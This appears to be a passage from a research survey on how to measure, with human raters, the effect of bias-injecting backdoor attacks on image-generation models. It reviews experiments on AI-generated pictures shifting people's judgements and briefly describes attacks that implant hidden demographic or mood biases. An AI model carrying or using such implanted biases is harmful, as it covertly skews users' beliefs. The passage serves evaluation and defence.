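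The varied sets reduced biased estimates in all four experiments, compared with the group that saw no images. The one-sided sets increased them in every experiment except the one about race and profession. Telling people that the images were made by an artist instead of AI made no significant difference.

These experiments probably show a larger effect than an ordinary attack would have. The one-sided sets were completely uniform, and participants had to describe features such as race or facial hair in every image just before giving their estimate. This drew attention to the feature an attacker would want to go unnoticed.

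Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked a less direct question in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. One hundred people repeatedly chose which of six faces, each a different combination of race and gender, was most likely to be a financial manager. Between two rounds of choices, they saw either Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men, or abstract fractal patterns. At the start, people chose the White man 32% of the time, about twice the one in six expected by chance. This share rose after people saw the generated pictures but not after they saw the fractals.

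People may not know how much a biased source has influenced them. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants judged the direction of moving dots and saw several algorithms' answers. They thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, but the measured influence was equal. The experiment did not test pictures, but if the result also holds for them, asking viewers whether an attack affected them would be of little use.

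In both picture experiments, judgements moved towards what people had seen. Alvero and colleagues found that they moved away from it in a simulated hiring task with 570 people. Each participant saw eight applicants with either ordinary photographs, retouched photographs or highly attractive AI-generated faces, mixed with twelve real candidates who were the same for everyone. Those who saw the AI-generated faces advanced 72.5% of the twelve to an interview, compared with 77.4% among those who saw ordinary photographs. They also rated the twelve lower on hireability and trustworthiness. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

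The AI-generated faces were more attractive, but they were also more polished and different in ethnic make-up, so the experiment doesn't show which feature caused the drop. It does show that the direction of a shift in pictures doesn't determine the direction of its effect. Gloomy pictures of a city might make viewers think worse of it, or they might make real photographs of the city look cheerful by comparison.

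An evaluator could test an attack directly by randomly assigning people to see clean or attacked pictures made from the same prompts and seeds, then asking them later about the pictures' subject without mentioning the pictures. For an 80% chance of detecting a standardised effect d, each group needs about 15.7/d² people, which is 63 for a medium effect of 0.5, 392 for 0.2 and 1,570 for 0.1. Detecting a subtle change of mood may well require the larger groups.

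### Limits of people as a yardstick

Human ratings are affordable for one attack but not for a broad search. Alvero and colleagues paid each rater $3.50 for about 51 faces, or roughly 7 cents a rating before fees and bonuses. At that rate, collecting 160 choices for each of 10,000 combinations of triggers and attributes would cost over $100,000. Language models can't easily replace human raters in experiments on influence. When Alvero and colleagues piloted several in the hiring task, the models could identify what the images showed but didn't consistently use that information in their decisions.

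The answers also depend on who the raters are. Alvero and colleagues used only adults in the United States as raters, and caution that their results reflect American standards of beauty. The choice of raters matters for mood, and even more for the cultural and religious biases that Huang and colleagues also injected. Huang and colleagues imagine a service that sends gloomier pictures to users in developing countries. Those users would be the right people to judge the pictures, since a street that looks run-down to one audience may look ordinary to another.

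People also have to be told what to look for. The question about negativity named the quality they were judging, and even the question about suspicion revealed that one picture might contain an implanted bias. More open instructions, such as "describe any difference", avoid this, but someone then has to sort the replies into categories.

Finally, some shifts are too small to see in one picture, or exist only across many. In one of Naseh and colleagues' attacks, for example, the share of images with old people rose from 43.9% to 68.8%. Suppose a viewer who judges age perfectly sees one independent picture from each model. In 39% of cases, only the attacked model's picture will show an old person. In 14%, only the clean model's will, and in the remaining 48% the two will match. With six pictures from each model, the attacked set will contain more old people 73% of the time, and the clean set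 will contain more 12% of the time. Showing people whole sets therefore works better than showing single pairs, though the task takes longer and viewers have many more details to compare.
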